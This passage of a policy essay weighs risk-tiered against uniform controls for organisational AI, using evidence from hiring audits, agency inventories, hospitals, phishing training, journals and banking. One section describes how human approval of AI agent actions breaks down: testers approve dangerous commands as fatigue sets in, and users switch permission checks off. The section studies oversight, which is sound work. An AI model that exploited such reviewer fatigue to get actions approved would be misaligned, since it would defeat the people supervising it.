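| Homeland Security, Justice, Commerce, Transportation, Health and Human Services | No updated figures | Had not published an updated inventory |

The gap between 90 uses at Veterans Affairs and one at Labor could be reasonable, because Veterans Affairs runs hospitals and its list includes AI that helps review colonoscopies and breast exams. But we can't tell from the counts alone whether Labor has few dangerous uses or rates its uses more leniently.

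The missing inventories are probably a bigger problem than the changed ratings. Homeland Security officers use an app called Mobile Fortify to photograph people and search a database for a biometric match. The department had rated the app as high-impact, so self-rating had worked. But without an updated inventory, the public could not see whether the required safeguards were in place.

### Correction or evasion?

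Lowering a rating is sometimes right. If Northgate had hurriedly put its meeting summarizer in the high tier, lowering the rating would free its reviewers to examine the scoring model. Staff would also have a reason to set initial ratings too low if ratings could never be lowered later.

Veterans Affairs retired four uses or moved them back to an earlier stage, so they no longer affected veterans in the same way. This removed both the duties and the exposure, as the memo intends. Energy, by contrast, kept its two tools and changed only their rating.

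Those tools, both at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, were Copilot for Microsoft 365, an office assistant, and Copilot Studio, which lets people build their own AI assistants. Energy may well have been right about the office assistant if staff used it for drafting and summarizing. Copilot Studio is harder to judge because its risk depends on what people build with it. The Environmental Protection Agency could also have been simply correcting its rating of the records system, since an agency can store documents without deciding anything about the people in them.

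All three ratings fell around the deadline, which looks suspicious, but a deadline is also when officials finally read their inventories carefully. An explanation of how staff use each tool would distinguish these possibilities better than the date does. Other agencies' ratings of the same software would also help. If most agencies had rated the office assistant low from the start, Energy's change would look like a correction.

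Agencies can openly request a waiver instead of lowering a tool's risk rating, but FedScoop found that few had used one. In the case it describes, the Department of Energy's chief AI officer had waived the independent review of a tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory that searches documents for lessons from past work, although the tool was not rated high-impact. Agencies may have struggled with the requirements even though few used waivers. An agency that requests a waiver has to admit that a control is missing, whereas one that lowers the rating no longer has to follow any of the minimum practices, so an agency that wanted to avoid attention would choose the lower rating.

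### What this says about s

In the earlier model of tiering, s is the share of dangerous uses that raters put in the high tier. Neither New York nor the federal government has measured s, but the New York figures can show how easily it could be low.

Of the 267 employers with jobs in the city, 14 posted an audit. If every employer that thought the law covered its tool posted one, s would be 14/16, or 0.88, if 16 of the 267 used tools that belonged in the covered tier, and 0.18 if 80 did. With the model's starting values, tiering costs more overall than a uniform rule once s falls below about 0.67, which would happen here if 21 or more of the employers, about 8 per cent, used such tools. Wright and colleagues found no reliable figure for how many do, although surveys suggest that AI is widespread in recruitment.

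The assumption is too simple, because some employers rated their tool correctly and commissioned an audit, then broke the law by hiding it. Counting them would raise s, but it would also lower e_t, the share of harm that the control prevents in the high tier, because an employer is under less pressure to fix its tool when nobody sees the audit.

The 23 employers who said the law did not apply may all have been telling the truth. A tool that counts for 33 per cent of a decision can do nearly as much harm as one that counts for 34 per cent, but only the second may need an audit. Organizations can therefore under-classify their tools because of how a tier is defined, as well as through dishonesty. Stricter enforcement would catch employers who lie about how much weight they give a tool, but not those who have lowered it below the threshold.

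The federal evidence gives less reason to suspect dishonesty, but there isn't much of it. FedScoop identified three tools that agencies kept using after lowering their risk ratings, and all three may have deserved the lower rating. But FedScoop could see only the uses that agencies had listed, and looking for lowered ratings would miss any dangerous tool that an agency had rated low from the start.

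### Would a uniform rule avoid the problem?

If New York required an audit for every AI hiring tool, Northgate would gain nothing by moving a percentage point from the score to the interview, but it could still argue that its tool wasn't AI. Inside Privacy's *NYC Artificial Intelligence Rule to Take Effect July 5, 2023* reports that the statute covers processes derived from "machine learning, statistical modeling, data analytics, or artificial intelligence". The statute excludes spreadsheets and calculators, even though a recruiter with a weighted formula in a spreadsheet can produce much the same ranking as a simple statistical model.

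Wright and colleagues suggest that the law should instead cover any system that turns job seekers' data into a score or ranking, however the employer built it or says it uses it. This would remove most of the employer's discretion, because it is hard to dispute whether a tool scores or ranks people. The rule would still apply only to hiring, so it would not treat all AI alike.

Illinois has banned discriminatory uses of AI in employment since January 2026. It also requires employers to give notice when they use AI for purposes the law covers, though it has postponed the detailed rules on notices. Connecticut's law takes effect in October 2027 and, according to Cunningham and Witt, applies when a tool's output is a "substantial factor" in an employment decision. Employers there will have to judge whether it is, much like the judgement required in New York.

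A uniform rule depends on teams honestly reporting which AI tools they use. New York City relies on its agencies to report theirs, according to Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026). A team can avoid a uniform control as easily as a tiered one by not reporting a tool, and it may have more reason to hide a harmless tool if reporting it means completing a twenty-page file.

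In the earlier model, a uniform control reaches every dangerous use. Suppose instead that teams report 80 per cent of dangerous uses under a uniform policy and 95 per cent under a tiered one, where most reports lead to little work. If the control prevents half the harm wherever it applies, the uniform policy prevents 40 per cent of the total. If raters recognize 90 per cent of the reported dangerous uses (s = 0.9), the tiered policy prevents 0.95 × 0.9 × 0.5, or about 43 per cent, so it is safer despite the rating errors.

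These percentages are invented, and nobody seems to have compared reporting under the two kinds of policy. FinCo's staff returned to unapproved tools when low-risk proposals waited for months, which suggests that heavy controls lead staff to hide some uses. But most of those uses were probably drafting and summarizing. If teams hide mainly harmless tools, a uniform rule loses little safety, but a tiered rule loses a great deal if the head of lending can get the scoring model rated low.

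## When do uniform controls only look rigorous?

An organization can apply the same control to every AI use and still leave people no safer. *Compliance theatre* means controls that produce evidence of care without reducing the intended risk. Some of New York's bias audits came close to this, because employers could comply by posting audit results that included few or none of their own applicants. Tiered controls can also become theatre, but compliance with a single rule is easy to prove, so an organization may keep the rule for years without checking whether it works.

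Few researchers have measured whether AI controls prevent harm. Better evidence comes from hospitals, security departments and academic journals, which have applied uniform rules to many people and sometimes measured the results.

### Drug warnings at two hospitals

When a doctor orders a drug by computer, hospital software can warn that the drug interacts badly with something the patient already takes. Doctors see so many of these warnings that they may stop reading them, which researchers call *alert fatigue*. *Tiering drug-drug interaction alerts by severity increases compliance rates* (Paterno, Maviglia and colleagues, 2009) examines 71,350 warnings from 2004 and 2005 at two academic medical centres that used the same checking service. One hospital presented every warning alike, while the other presented them by severity and blocked the order for the most severe, which is called a hard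 stop.

| Share of warnings that doctors heeded | Hospital without tiers | Hospital with tiers |
|---|---|---|
| Most severe | 34% | 100% |
| Moderately severe | 10% | 29% |
| All warnings | 10% | 29% |

At the hospital without tiers, doctors overrode about two-thirds of the warnings about the most dangerous drug combinations. Doctors at the tiered hospital heeded all of these warnings, but a hard stop left them little choice. The moderately severe warnings are a fairer test of sorting by severity, and doctors at the tiered hospital heeded nearly three times as many of them. The two hospitals may have differed in other ways, though, and changing a prescription does not always prevent an injury.

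Doctors are often right to override a warning. *Drug interaction alerts in older primary care patients* found that only one alert in eleven justified action before the patient's next regular visit. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Alanazi, alalawi and Aldosari, 2023) found that doctors at a Saudi hospital overrode 92.2 per cent of 7,098 alerts in 2020. But their most common reasons were that they would monitor the patient (33 per cent) or adjust the dose (27.1 per cent) as recommended. If they did so, the warning worked even though the log recorded an override. A high override rate therefore doesn't prove that a control has failed. The problem at the hospital without tiered alerts was that doctors overrode most of the severe warnings too.

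In the earlier model, tiering is safer than a uniform control when s·e_t exceeds e_u. If the share of warnings heeded equals the share of harm prevented, e_u and e_t are 0.34 and 1 for the most severe warnings, and 0.10 and 0.29 for the moderate ones. In both cases, tiering is safer if more than about 34 per cent of the dangerous cases are put in the right tier. That is a low bar, but the first pair of figures depends on the hard stop, and an AI committee reading proposals may not tire in the same way as a doctor clicking through warnings.

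Sorting the warnings by severity is still hard. According to *Criteria for assessing high-priority drug-drug interactions for clinical decision support*, experts regard it as one of the most important ways to reduce overriding, but they have no clear consensus on what the classes should be. The companies that compile the warnings also have to rate each pair of drugs for a generic patient, because they know nothing about the real one. An AI vendor has the same difficulty because it doesn't know how each customer will use its product.

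### A person to approve every output

A common uniform control for AI requires a person to review everything the system produces. The rule takes one sentence to write, and each approval leaves a record. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) calls human oversight the safeguard that every legal regime relies on.

Claude Code, Anthropic's AI agent, writes software and runs commands on a programmer's computer. By default, it used to ask the programmer for permission before acting. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports a test of how well people handled those requests. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers and, partway through each session, replaced one request with a plainly dangerous command. Only 143 of the testers (13.6 per cent) refused it. The share who refused fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after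 fifty or more requests.

The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had little to lose from a bad command. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it was replacing the requests with an automated check. But the fall during a session is what alert fatigue would produce. The automated check blocked 89 per cent of the same commands, so a uniform control can work well when software applies it.

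Fatigue explains only part of the failure, since about five in six testers approved the dangerous command even early on. Suppose a reviewer at Northgate performs like these testers and faces 1,000 outputs, ten of them dangerous. If she reviews them all and catches 5 per cent of the dangerous ones, she will find 0.5 on average. If Northgate first sorts the outputs and gives her only forty, including nine of the dangerous ones, she might catch 17 per cent of those, or about 1.5. That is three times as many, but most of the dangerous outputs still get through.

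The kind of decision a reviewer faces may matter as much as how often she faces it. Claude Code's users approved 97 per cent of requests to run individual actions but rejected 39 per cent of the plans it proposed. Programmers may reject a plan simply because they would have done the job differently, so the two figures are not directly comparable. Still, a plan usually gives a reviewer more to think about than the fiftieth request to run a command.

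People also tend to rely too much on a machine's suggestions, which is called *automation bias*. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomized experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI system's suggestions for labelling data. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort. If Northgate's underwriter can confirm a refusal with one click but has to write a page to overturn it, the form will discourage her from overturning any.

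She may also repeat the scoring model's mistakes. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes an experiment in which seeing a model's score did not make people's decisions more accurate, and in some conditions widened the racial disparity in them, because people anchored on the number. Northgate could ask the underwriter to reach her own view before she sees the score. That would slow her down, so it is practical for a few hundred refusals but hardly for every output of every system.

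Human review can work very well, however. *For the record*, a review of software that writes up medical consultations, reports that having people check notes made by speech recognition cut clinically significant errors from 63.6 to 7.8 per cent. Reviewers found it harder to spot what the software had left out. A clinician who was in the room knows what the patient said, much as the organizer of a meeting knows roughly what people agreed, but someone in compliance who samples the notes a month later has nothing to compare them with.

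Careful review also takes time. In simulations, clinicians spent an average of 4.5 minutes editing each draft, so 1,000 drafts would take 75 hours. If an organization requires review of every draft but allows only ten seconds for each, its control is different from the one that cut the errors, even if the policy wording is the same.

Organizations sometimes create the extra work themselves by applying AI to everything. A New York health system had AI draft a reply to every patient message, including the 80 per cent that never received a reply, according to *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025). The 75 staff in the study used fewer than one draft in five.

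*Flow-by-Flow* (2026) argues that overloaded reviewers keep approving at the usual rate, but in batches or on the strength of the applicant's reputation. The paper offers no data for this. If it is right, the failure will be hard to see from outside, because the number of approvals stays the same. At FinCo, overloaded committees let the queue grow instead, which harmed the business but made the problem visible to the board.

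### Security training for everyone

Many organizations train all their staff to recognize *phishing*, fraudulent emails that trick people into clicking a link or giving away a password. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) tested two kinds of training on 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health, a large hospital system.

The hospital randomly divided employees into five groups and, for eight months in 2023, sent them a fake phishing email about once a month. In four groups, anyone who clicked the link saw a training page, which was either general or about that email, and either static or interactive. In the fifth group, anyone who clicked saw an error message.

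The trained groups' click rate was 1.7 percentage points lower than the untrained group's. The wording of the email mattered far more. Fewer than 2 per cent of employees fell for a message about their Outlook password, while about 31 per cent fell for one about vacation policy, with or without training. More than half of the training sessions ended within ten seconds, and employees completed only 24 per cent of them.

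The hospital also required an annual security course. Employees who had finished it in the previous month clicked about as often as those who had last taken it over a year earlier. This part of the study is weaker, because everyone had to take the course and nobody assigned the dates at random. If the course had a small benefit that never faded, comparing recent with older training would not reveal it.

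Interactive training may be better. Employees who completed an interactive lesson were 19 per cent less likely to fail a later test than those who received one but didn't finish it. This is probably not just because careful people are more likely to finish a lesson, since employees who finished a static page did no better than those who didn't. But the hospital could not get most people to complete the interactive lessons.

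Ho and colleagues trace the popularity of training to older research that supported it and to pressure from industry and regulators for actions that outsiders can verify. In many of the older studies, laboratory volunteers gave the lessons far more attention than employees do at work. Organizations also train staff to satisfy insurers, and the US health department recommends annual courses and monthly phishing tests for medium and large healthcare organizations. On average, 83.7 per cent of the hospital's employees were up to date with the annual course. An auditor could confirm that figure in minutes, but being up to date had no detectable connection with whether an employee clicked in the phishing tests.

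This doesn't prove that compulsory AI training fails, since using a chatbot well is a different skill from spotting a fraudulent email. Northgate could test its AI course cheaply by randomly choosing which employees take it first and comparing the two groups' mistakes before the second group takes it.

### Passwords that expire

For many years, organizations made everyone change their passwords every few months to lock out intruders who had learned an old one. In 2016 the FTC, the US consumer protection agency, described research that cast doubt on the practice. Researchers at the University of North Carolina had studied the password histories of more than 10,000 closed accounts whose owners had changed their passwords every three months. People tended to make small changes, such as raising a number by one. An attacker who knew a user's previous password could guess the next one in fewer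 than five tries for 17 per cent of the accounts. An attacker who had also stolen the file of scrambled passwords, and could make unlimited guesses, could find the next password within three seconds for 41 per cent.

These percentages cover only the 7,752 accounts where the researchers had already cracked an earlier password, so they probably overstate the problem for people with strong passwords. The FTC acknowledged that nobody had yet run a controlled study of how expiry rules affect behaviour. Surveys and interviews also provided evidence that people who expect to change a password choose a weaker one to begin with.

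NIST stopped recommending regular password changes in 2016. Its *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) now forbid organizations that follow them from requiring periodic changes, but mandate a change if there is evidence that a password has been compromised. NIST replaced a uniform control with one that responds to evidence of danger.

Many organizations kept the old rule. Germany's information security office, the BSI, advised against routine password expiry in 2020, but *Evolution of Password Expiry in Companies* (Gerlitz, Häring and colleagues, 2023) found that 45 per cent of respondents still worked for companies that used it. The survey had only 80 respondents, recruited through the BSI's own newsletter, so companies in general may have been slower to change. In the United States, *Measuring NIST Authentication Standards Compliance by Higher Education Institutions* (2024) found that 27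 per cent of 135 colleges and universities required everyone to change passwords regularly, and that some knowingly departed from NIST's advice.

Some German respondents believed that password expiry made their companies more secure, and others said that somebody still demanded it. A third reason, that some companies could not detect a compromised account, is harder to criticize. The BSI accepts regular changes as a fallback in that case, so part of the 45 per cent may reflect a sensible choice by firms with few alternatives. Keeping expiry because it appears on a customer's questionnaire is more fairly called security theatre.

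### Disclosure that nobody can check

Academic journals adopted a uniform AI rule after ChatGPT appeared. Most of those with a policy let authors use AI for writing if they disclose it. He and Bu (2025), in *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge*, collected the policies of 5,114 journals and estimated from word patterns how much AI text 5.2 million papers contained. About 70 per cent of the journals had a policy, but AI text increased at much the same rate in those without one.

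He and Bu then searched the full text of 75,172 papers published since 2023 and found 76, or about 0.1 per cent, that disclosed using AI for writing. In early 2025 they estimated that about forty papers used AI for every one that disclosed it. Two-thirds of the disclosures came from journals with a policy, which is close to the share of journals that had one. Authors may therefore have been no more likely to disclose AI use where a policy required it, but this comparison is rough because journals vary in size.

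The true disclosure rate is probably higher than 0.1 per cent, because the search covered only methods sections and acknowledgements, and some journals ask authors to disclose AI use elsewhere, such as in a cover letter. The estimates of AI text apply to large groups of papers, not individual ones, and may count formulaic prose or the English of non-native speakers as AI writing. He and Bu also didn't know when each journal adopted its policy, and some rules may have been too new to affect published papers.

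Authors have reasons not to disclose AI help. The rules can be unclear about how much help counts, and authors may fear harsher reviews if they disclose. An honest author is then worse off than a silent one, much like a New York employer that publishes a bad audit. A journal can do little about this because it can't reliably check. *Flow-by-Flow* notes that in one test, widely used detectors wrongly labelled more than half of the essays by non-native English writers as AI-generated.

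Yet nearly 800 more journals adopted a disclosure requirement between January and October 2025. Publishing bodies had recommended such rules in 2023, and major publishers followed. He and Bu did not ask journals why they kept theirs, but a journal can adopt a disclosure rule by adding little more than a paragraph to its website, and an editor without one would have to explain its absence after a scandal.

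### Do strict rules make people hide their AI use?

The journal data show that people often use AI without declaring it, but they don't show that strict rules cause this. Only 27 of the 5,114 journals banned AI outright, which is too few to compare with the rest.

Data on Claude Code suggest a different kind of evasion. By June 2026, 62 per cent of its users had bypassed permission checks or told it to stop asking about certain commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off. The payroll company Gusto adopted the automated check because fatigue was pushing its engineers towards bypassing permission checks altogether. This fits the idea that constant requests drive people to avoid a control. But Anthropic did not compare these users with others who received fewer requests, and some programmers would probably have turned the checks off anyway.

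Shadow AI in ordinary workplaces is even harder to study, partly because the term covers any unapproved AI tool. When a company bans all AI, every existing use becomes shadow AI, even if nobody changes what they do. Strict companies will therefore appear to have more of it simply because more of their employees' AI use counts as unapproved.

Staff use of unapproved tools can also lead to a strict policy, rather than result from one, as happened at FinCo. Shadow AI later increased there while proposals waited for approval, which suggests that the delays contributed, but public chatbots were also improving and spreading then. Without a similar firm for comparison, nobody can say how much of the increase was due to the delays.

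Employee surveys are a poor way to settle the question, because someone who hides AI use from an employer may hide it from a pollster too. Employees may also not know what counts as hiding, especially at companies that tolerate AI without clear guidelines, as many German manufacturers do.

A company could run a better test by giving half its departments, chosen at random, a fast approval route for low-risk tools six months before the others. It could then use network logs to compare how much traffic each half sent to outside AI services. The logs would miss employees who used their own phones, but they wouldn't rely on employees to report their use honestly, and the definition of an outside service would stay the same.

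### Why empty controls survive

In 1977 the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan proposed that organizations adopt committees, policies and procedures partly because outsiders expect a respectable organization to have them. Following every rule exactly would often get in the way of the work, so organizations keep their formal rules separate from daily practice, which Meyer and Rowan called *decoupling*. Managers avoid checking too closely whether employees follow the rules and trust them to do their jobs sensibly.

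The safety researchers Drew Rae and David Provan describe a related problem with a different cause. They distinguish *safety work*, which is what an organization does in the name of safety, from the safety of the work itself. Briefings, forms and audits are safety work whether or not they prevent accidents. Rae, Provan and colleagues call safety work that doesn't help *safety clutter*. One source of clutter is generalization, where an organization takes a measure that makes sense in one place and applies it everywhere. Northgate's twenty-page file, for example, may be useful for the scoring model but is clutter for the summarizer.

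Unnecessary controls are easier to add than to remove, because a manager who removes one may get the blame for the next incident. That may be one reason some German companies kept password expiry after the official advice changed.

Decoupling and clutter call for different remedies. The journals' disclosure rule looks like decoupling, because most authors seem not to follow it. Enforcement might help if journals had a reliable way to check. The annual security course looks more like clutter. Most employees completed it on time, but those who had just taken it were no better at avoiding phishing, so raising the completion rate from 83.7 to 100 per cent would probably add training without any benefit.

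Frimpong (2026) goes further in *The Governance Inversion Hypothesis*, proposing that regulation can leave organizations with less control over their AI than they had before. In this account, as rules multiply, authority spreads across legal, risk, ethics and technology teams, while vendors run the systems. Everyone can then object, but it is unclear who can step in. FinCo's uncoordinated reviewers fit part of this description, but Frimpong calls the propositions exploratory and does not test them. A reasonable test would measure how long similar firms take to switch off a faulty AI system before and after a new law applies to some of them. If the firms under the new law became faster, that would be evidence against the hypothesis.

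### Approvals without safeguards in federal agencies

The conference paper *Governance Readiness Gaps in Organizational AI Deployment* (dos Santos and Mosconi, 2026) analysed 1,757 entries in the US government's public inventory of its AI uses. Most entries reported that an internal review had approved the use, but only a small fraction reported substantive safeguards. The researchers call this "governance theater" and find that sorting uses by risk did not fix it.

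The inventory contains what agencies chose or had to report, so an empty field can mean that a safeguard is missing, that the agency didn't have to answer, or that nobody filled in the form. Federal policy also sets the strictest requirements for the riskiest uses. An agency that approves a spam filter without an appeals process has acted proportionately, so a low overall rate of safeguards isn't evidence that controls only look rigorous unless dangerous uses lack safeguards too. The finding about risk tiers suggests that some do, but confirming this would require checking the systems themselves.

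dos Santos and Mosconi also found that approvals went together with deployment, while substantive safeguards went together with less of it. The first result is unsurprising if agencies need approval before they launch. The second has at least two explanations. Safeguards may be stopping or delaying dangerous systems, which is part of their job, or they may be burdening harmless ones. The inventory can't distinguish between these, but a control that sometimes prevents a launch is at least affecting what the agency does.

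If the researchers' reading is correct, uniform controls are not the only cause of compliance theatre. These agencies had risk tiers and still produced more approvals than safeguards. Tiers free up reviewers' time, but somebody has to spend that time examining the dangerous systems.

### What a ritual can still do

A control that fails at its main purpose may still remind people of a danger, deter the careless, build habits or leave useful records.

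The phishing research supports the first two. Ho and colleagues describe an experiment by Lain and others in which employees who received training did no better than employees who only received emails warning of consequences if they failed again. Training brought a small improvement, which apparently came from the reminder rather than the lessons. This partly justifies the training, but it also suggests that a warning email could replace it and take less time. If each of UC San Diego Health's 19,789 employees spent half an hour (an invented figure) a year on a course, the total would be nearly 10,000 hours, about as much as six people work in a year, whereas a warning email takes each employee a minute to read.

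The evidence on habits is thinner. A study of 7,089 Korean organizations found that those whose staff spent more time on security training had fewer incidents. Years of training may make a workforce more careful in a way that comparing individual employees would miss. But organizations that spend more on training probably spend more on other security too. In the journals, disclosure of AI use rose from 0.01 per cent of papers in early 2023 to 0.43 per cent in early 2025. He and Bu see this as a possible sign that policies are gradually making authors more open. Disclosures would also rise if more authors used AI and the same share of them disclosed it.

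Records can be useful even when the review behind them was superficial. If a vendor announces a fault in a language model, a firm with an entry for every AI system can find out that afternoon which of its systems use that model. But a benefit like this often justifies only a small part of the process. Northgate would need one line per system for it, not twenty pages.

### Telling theatre from a working control

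Completion rates and approval counts are easy to report, but they don't show whether a control works. For each control, Northgate could also collect a figure that would look bad if the control were only for show.

| Control | What Northgate can easily report | What would test the control |
|---|---|---|
| Underwriter reviews every refusal | 100% reviewed | Share of planted errors she catches |
| AI training for all staff | 98% completed | Mistakes by trained staff and by staff still waiting for the course |
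| AI committee approves every system | 1,000 approvals | What the committee changed or stopped, and why |
| Staff declare their use of AI | Number of declarations | Declarations compared with the logs of AI tools |

Some warning signs are visible without an experiment. If reviewers spend ten seconds on a twenty-page file, they aren't reading it. If their approval rate stays the same when the number of cases doubles, they may have stopped judging each case. People who look for ways around a control consider it a nuisance, though they may be wrong. Anyone assessing the control can also ask what evidence would persuade the firm to drop it, and who has the authority to do so.

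None of these signs is conclusive. A committee that never rejects anything may be approving applications without scrutiny, or it may be so well respected that teams fix their systems before applying. A good reviewer would also reject few cases if nearly all of them were harmless.

Planted errors can distinguish between these possibilities. Northgate could invent twenty loan applicants whom the scoring model had clearly been wrong to refuse, and mix their files into the underwriter's normal work over a few months. If she usually catches 80 per cent of such errors, she has only about a 0.3 per cent chance of finding ten or fewer. If she performs like Anthropic's testers, she will find about three. Northgate should also include some invented refusals that are correct, because an underwriter who overturned every refusal would catch all twenty errors without reading the files.

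## When do uniform controls make people safer?

The best evidence for uniform controls comes from hospitals. In a large randomized trial, treating every intensive-care patient prevented more infections than identifying high-risk patients and treating only them. However, hospitals got little from giving every doctor the same drug warnings or every employee the same phishing training. Banking, airport security and computer logins provide further arguments for uniformity, but each holds only under certain conditions.

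### Treating every patient

MRSA is a form of the bacterium *Staphylococcus aureus* that resists many common antibiotics. People can carry it in the nose without falling ill, but it is dangerous if it reaches the blood of someone in intensive care. In *Targeted versus Universal Decolonization to Prevent ICU Infection* (2013), Huang, Septimus and colleagues tested three ways of preventing such infections in 43 American hospitals. They randomly assigned each hospital to one strategy, followed 74,256 patients over 18 months, and compared each group of hospitals with its own record from an earlier year.

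| Strategy | What the hospitals did | Change in MRSA found in patients' clinical samples | Change in bloodstream infections of any kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screen and isolate | Tested patients on admission and took extra precautions with carriers | −8% | −1% |
| Treat carriers | Did the same, and gave carriers a nasal antibiotic and daily antiseptic washes for five days | −25% | −22% |
| Treat everyone | Skipped the test, gave every patient the nasal antibiotic for five days and washed them with antiseptic throughout their stay | −37% | −44% |

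The 44 per cent figure probably overstates the benefit of treating everyone. The hospitals that treated everyone began with 6.1 bloodstream infections per 1,000 patient-days and ended with 3.6, while those that treated carriers went from 4.8 to 3.7, so the two groups ended with almost the same rate. By chance, the first group included three of the four hospitals that performed transplants, which explains much of its higher starting rate. Huang and colleagues got similar results after adjusting for patients' other illnesses. The MRSA figures don't have this problem, because the hospitals that treated everyone started with a lower rate than those that treated carriers (3.4 against 4.3) and also ended with a lower one (2.1 against 3.2). The trial was too small to show whether any strategy saved lives.

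The difficulty of identifying carriers explains only part of the result. Test results arrived the next day, whereas universal treatment could start at once. It also reached carriers whom the test had missed, as *Impact of active screening for methicillin-resistant Staphylococcus aureus (MRSA) and decolonization* notes. But the antiseptic also killed many other bacteria that the hospitals had not tested for, leaving fewer for other patients to catch. The hospitals that treated only carriers had sorted patients by one danger, although the treatment worked against several. Northgate would make the same mistake if it rated its AI systems only by how badly they could discriminate. The meeting summarizer would get the lowest risk rating, even though its recordings might contain the bank's most confidential information.

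Universal treatment was also mild and fairly cheap. Seven patients in the trial had side effects, all itching or a rash. Hospitals prevented one bloodstream infection for every 99 patients treated, and they saved the cost of the test, which *Patient Isolation Precautions* puts at about $50 per patient. The main worry is that widespread use could breed resistant bacteria, which would harm future patients.

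"Everyone" here meant everyone in intensive care. The professional guidance in *Strategies to prevent methicillin-resistant Staphylococcus aureus transmission and infection in acute-care hospitals* describes treating either carriers or whole high-risk populations. The hospitals had in effect already put these patients in a high-risk tier, and uniform treatment worked within it. The closest equivalent at Northgate would be to validate every lending model the same way, without asking which ones looked suspicious, but the trial doesn't support extending that validation to the summarizer.

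### Two measures of a bank's safety

Bank regulators have tried both uniform and risk-based measures of a bank's capital, which absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. The *risk-weighted capital ratio* divides capital by the bank's assets, with safer assets counted at less than their full value. The *leverage ratio* divides capital by total assets, regardless of risk.

Suppose a bank has 4 of capital and 100 of assets, made up of 30 in government bonds, 50 in mortgages and 20 in company loans. If the risk weights are zero for bonds, 50 per cent for mortgages and 100 per cent for company loans, the risk-weighted assets are 45 and the risk-weighted ratio is 8.9 per cent. The leverage ratio is 4 per cent. If the bank swaps its company loans for government bonds, the risk-weighted ratio rises to 16 per cent, while the leverage ratio stays at 4 per cent. The swap makes the bank safer if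 the weights are right, but only makes it look safer if the bonds are riskier than the regulators thought.

In *Taking uncertainty seriously*, Aikman, Galesic and colleagues (2014) compared how well the leverage ratio and the risk-weighted capital ratio, measured before the financial crisis, would have predicted which banks failed. Their sample was 116 large banks from 25 countries, 42 of which failed between 2007 and 2009, counting most government rescues as failures. For each ratio, they found the cut-off that best separated the failed banks from the survivors. For the leverage ratio, this was 4.15 per cent, and the share of failed banks below it was about 40 percentage points higher than the share of surviving banks. A perfect measure would give a difference of 100 points, and a useless one 0. The risk-weighted ratio did considerably worse, so the official risk weights made the prediction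 less accurate.

It seems odd that throwing away information about risk could help. Aikman and colleagues explain it by splitting a method's error into parts:

prediction error = bias² + variance + noise

Bias is how far a method's answers are off on average. Variance is how much those answers would change if the method had learned from different past cases. A detailed method usually has less bias, but with few cases to learn from, it fits chance details of those cases, and its variance rises. In simulations, simple methods were more likely to outperform detailed ones when data were scarce and extreme losses fairly common. Many firms rate AI under similar conditions. If Northgate scores each system on twenty weighted questions but has seen only two serious failures, it can't know which questions deserve the most weight.

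Banks also worked around the risk weights. The Bank of England's *Constraining discretion in bank regulation* reports that regulators felt risk had moved into the asset classes with lower weights under Basel I, the 1988 international agreement. New York's employers can do something similar by giving a hiring tool's score less weight.

This evidence has limits. Aikman and colleagues chose each cut-off using the same banks on which they scored it, which makes every measure look better than it would on new banks. They could test only Basel I's crude weights, not the finer ones that came later. The leverage ratio also predicted failure less well among American banks, which already had to meet a minimum ratio. A measure that predicts failure may not prevent it, because requiring the same capital for every asset gives a bank a reason to replace its safe assets with risky ones that pay more.

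Regulators therefore ended up using both the leverage ratio and risk-weighted capital. Andrew Haldane, then the Bank of England's executive director for financial stability, made the best-known case for simple rules in a 2012 speech. He wanted the leverage ratio placed on an equal footing with risk-weighted capital, not in its place, according to the Bank of England's summary in *The dog and the frisbee* (2012). Basel III adopted a minimum leverage ratio of 3 per cent, which Haldane thought too low, according to American Banker's *U.K.'s Haldane*. The lenders' association BSA told a British review that the leverage ratio should only be a cross-check. BSA's *Responses to questions in the Leverage Ratio Review Interim Report* warned that a high minimum would become the main influence on how much capital low-risk lenders had to hold.

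Suppose the example bank must hold capital worth at least 8 per cent of its risk-weighted assets and at least 3 per cent of its total assets. With company loans, the risk-based rule requires 3.6 and the uniform rule requires 3, so the bank must hold 3.6. After the swap into bonds, the risk-based rule requires only 2, but the bank must still hold 3 because of the uniform rule. The uniform minimum limits the damage when the risk ratings are wrong, and the risk-based rule still makes risky banks hold more.

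### Whom to search at an airport

Press showed in *Strong profiling is not mathematically optimal for discovering rare malfeasors* (2009) that searching people at a checkpoint in proportion to the risk they pose can be no better than searching at random.

Suppose exactly one of N regular travellers is a threat. Person i is the threat with probability p_i, and guards search that person with probability q_i in each round, without remembering earlier searches. The guards can search M people per round on average, so the q_i add up to M.

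1. If person i is the threat, it takes 1/q_i passes on average until the first search. Someone whom guards search one time in ten gets through nine times on average before a search on the tenth.
2. Averaged over everyone who might be the threat, the expected number of passes is Σ p_i/q_i.
3. Raising q_i slightly reduces this sum at a rate of p_i/q_i². If that rate were higher for one traveller than for another, guards could do better by moving effort from the second to the first. At the best allocation, p_i/q_i² is therefore the same for everyone.
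4. It follows that q_i is proportional to √p_i.

Someone who is 100 times more likely to be the threat should therefore face only ten times as many searches. Searching everyone equally sets each q_i to M/N, so the sum is N/M. Searching in full proportion to risk sets each q_i to M·p_i, so each of the N terms is 1/M and the sum is again N/M.

The table applies this to 1,000 travellers and ten searches per round. Ten of the travellers are each 100 times more likely to be the threat than any of the other 990.

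| Policy | Search rate, ten riskiest | Search rate, the rest | Average passes until guards search the threat | Chance of searching the threat on the first pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone equally | 1% | 1% | 100 | 1% |
| In proportion to risk | 50% | 0.5% | 100 | 25% |
| By the square root of risk | 9.2% | 0.92% | 60 | 5% |
| Only the ten riskiest | 100% | 0% | No limit | 50% |

Proportional searching wastes effort because guards keep searching the same ten people, at most one of whom is the threat. There is nearly a 50 per cent chance that the threat is someone else, whom they hardly ever search.

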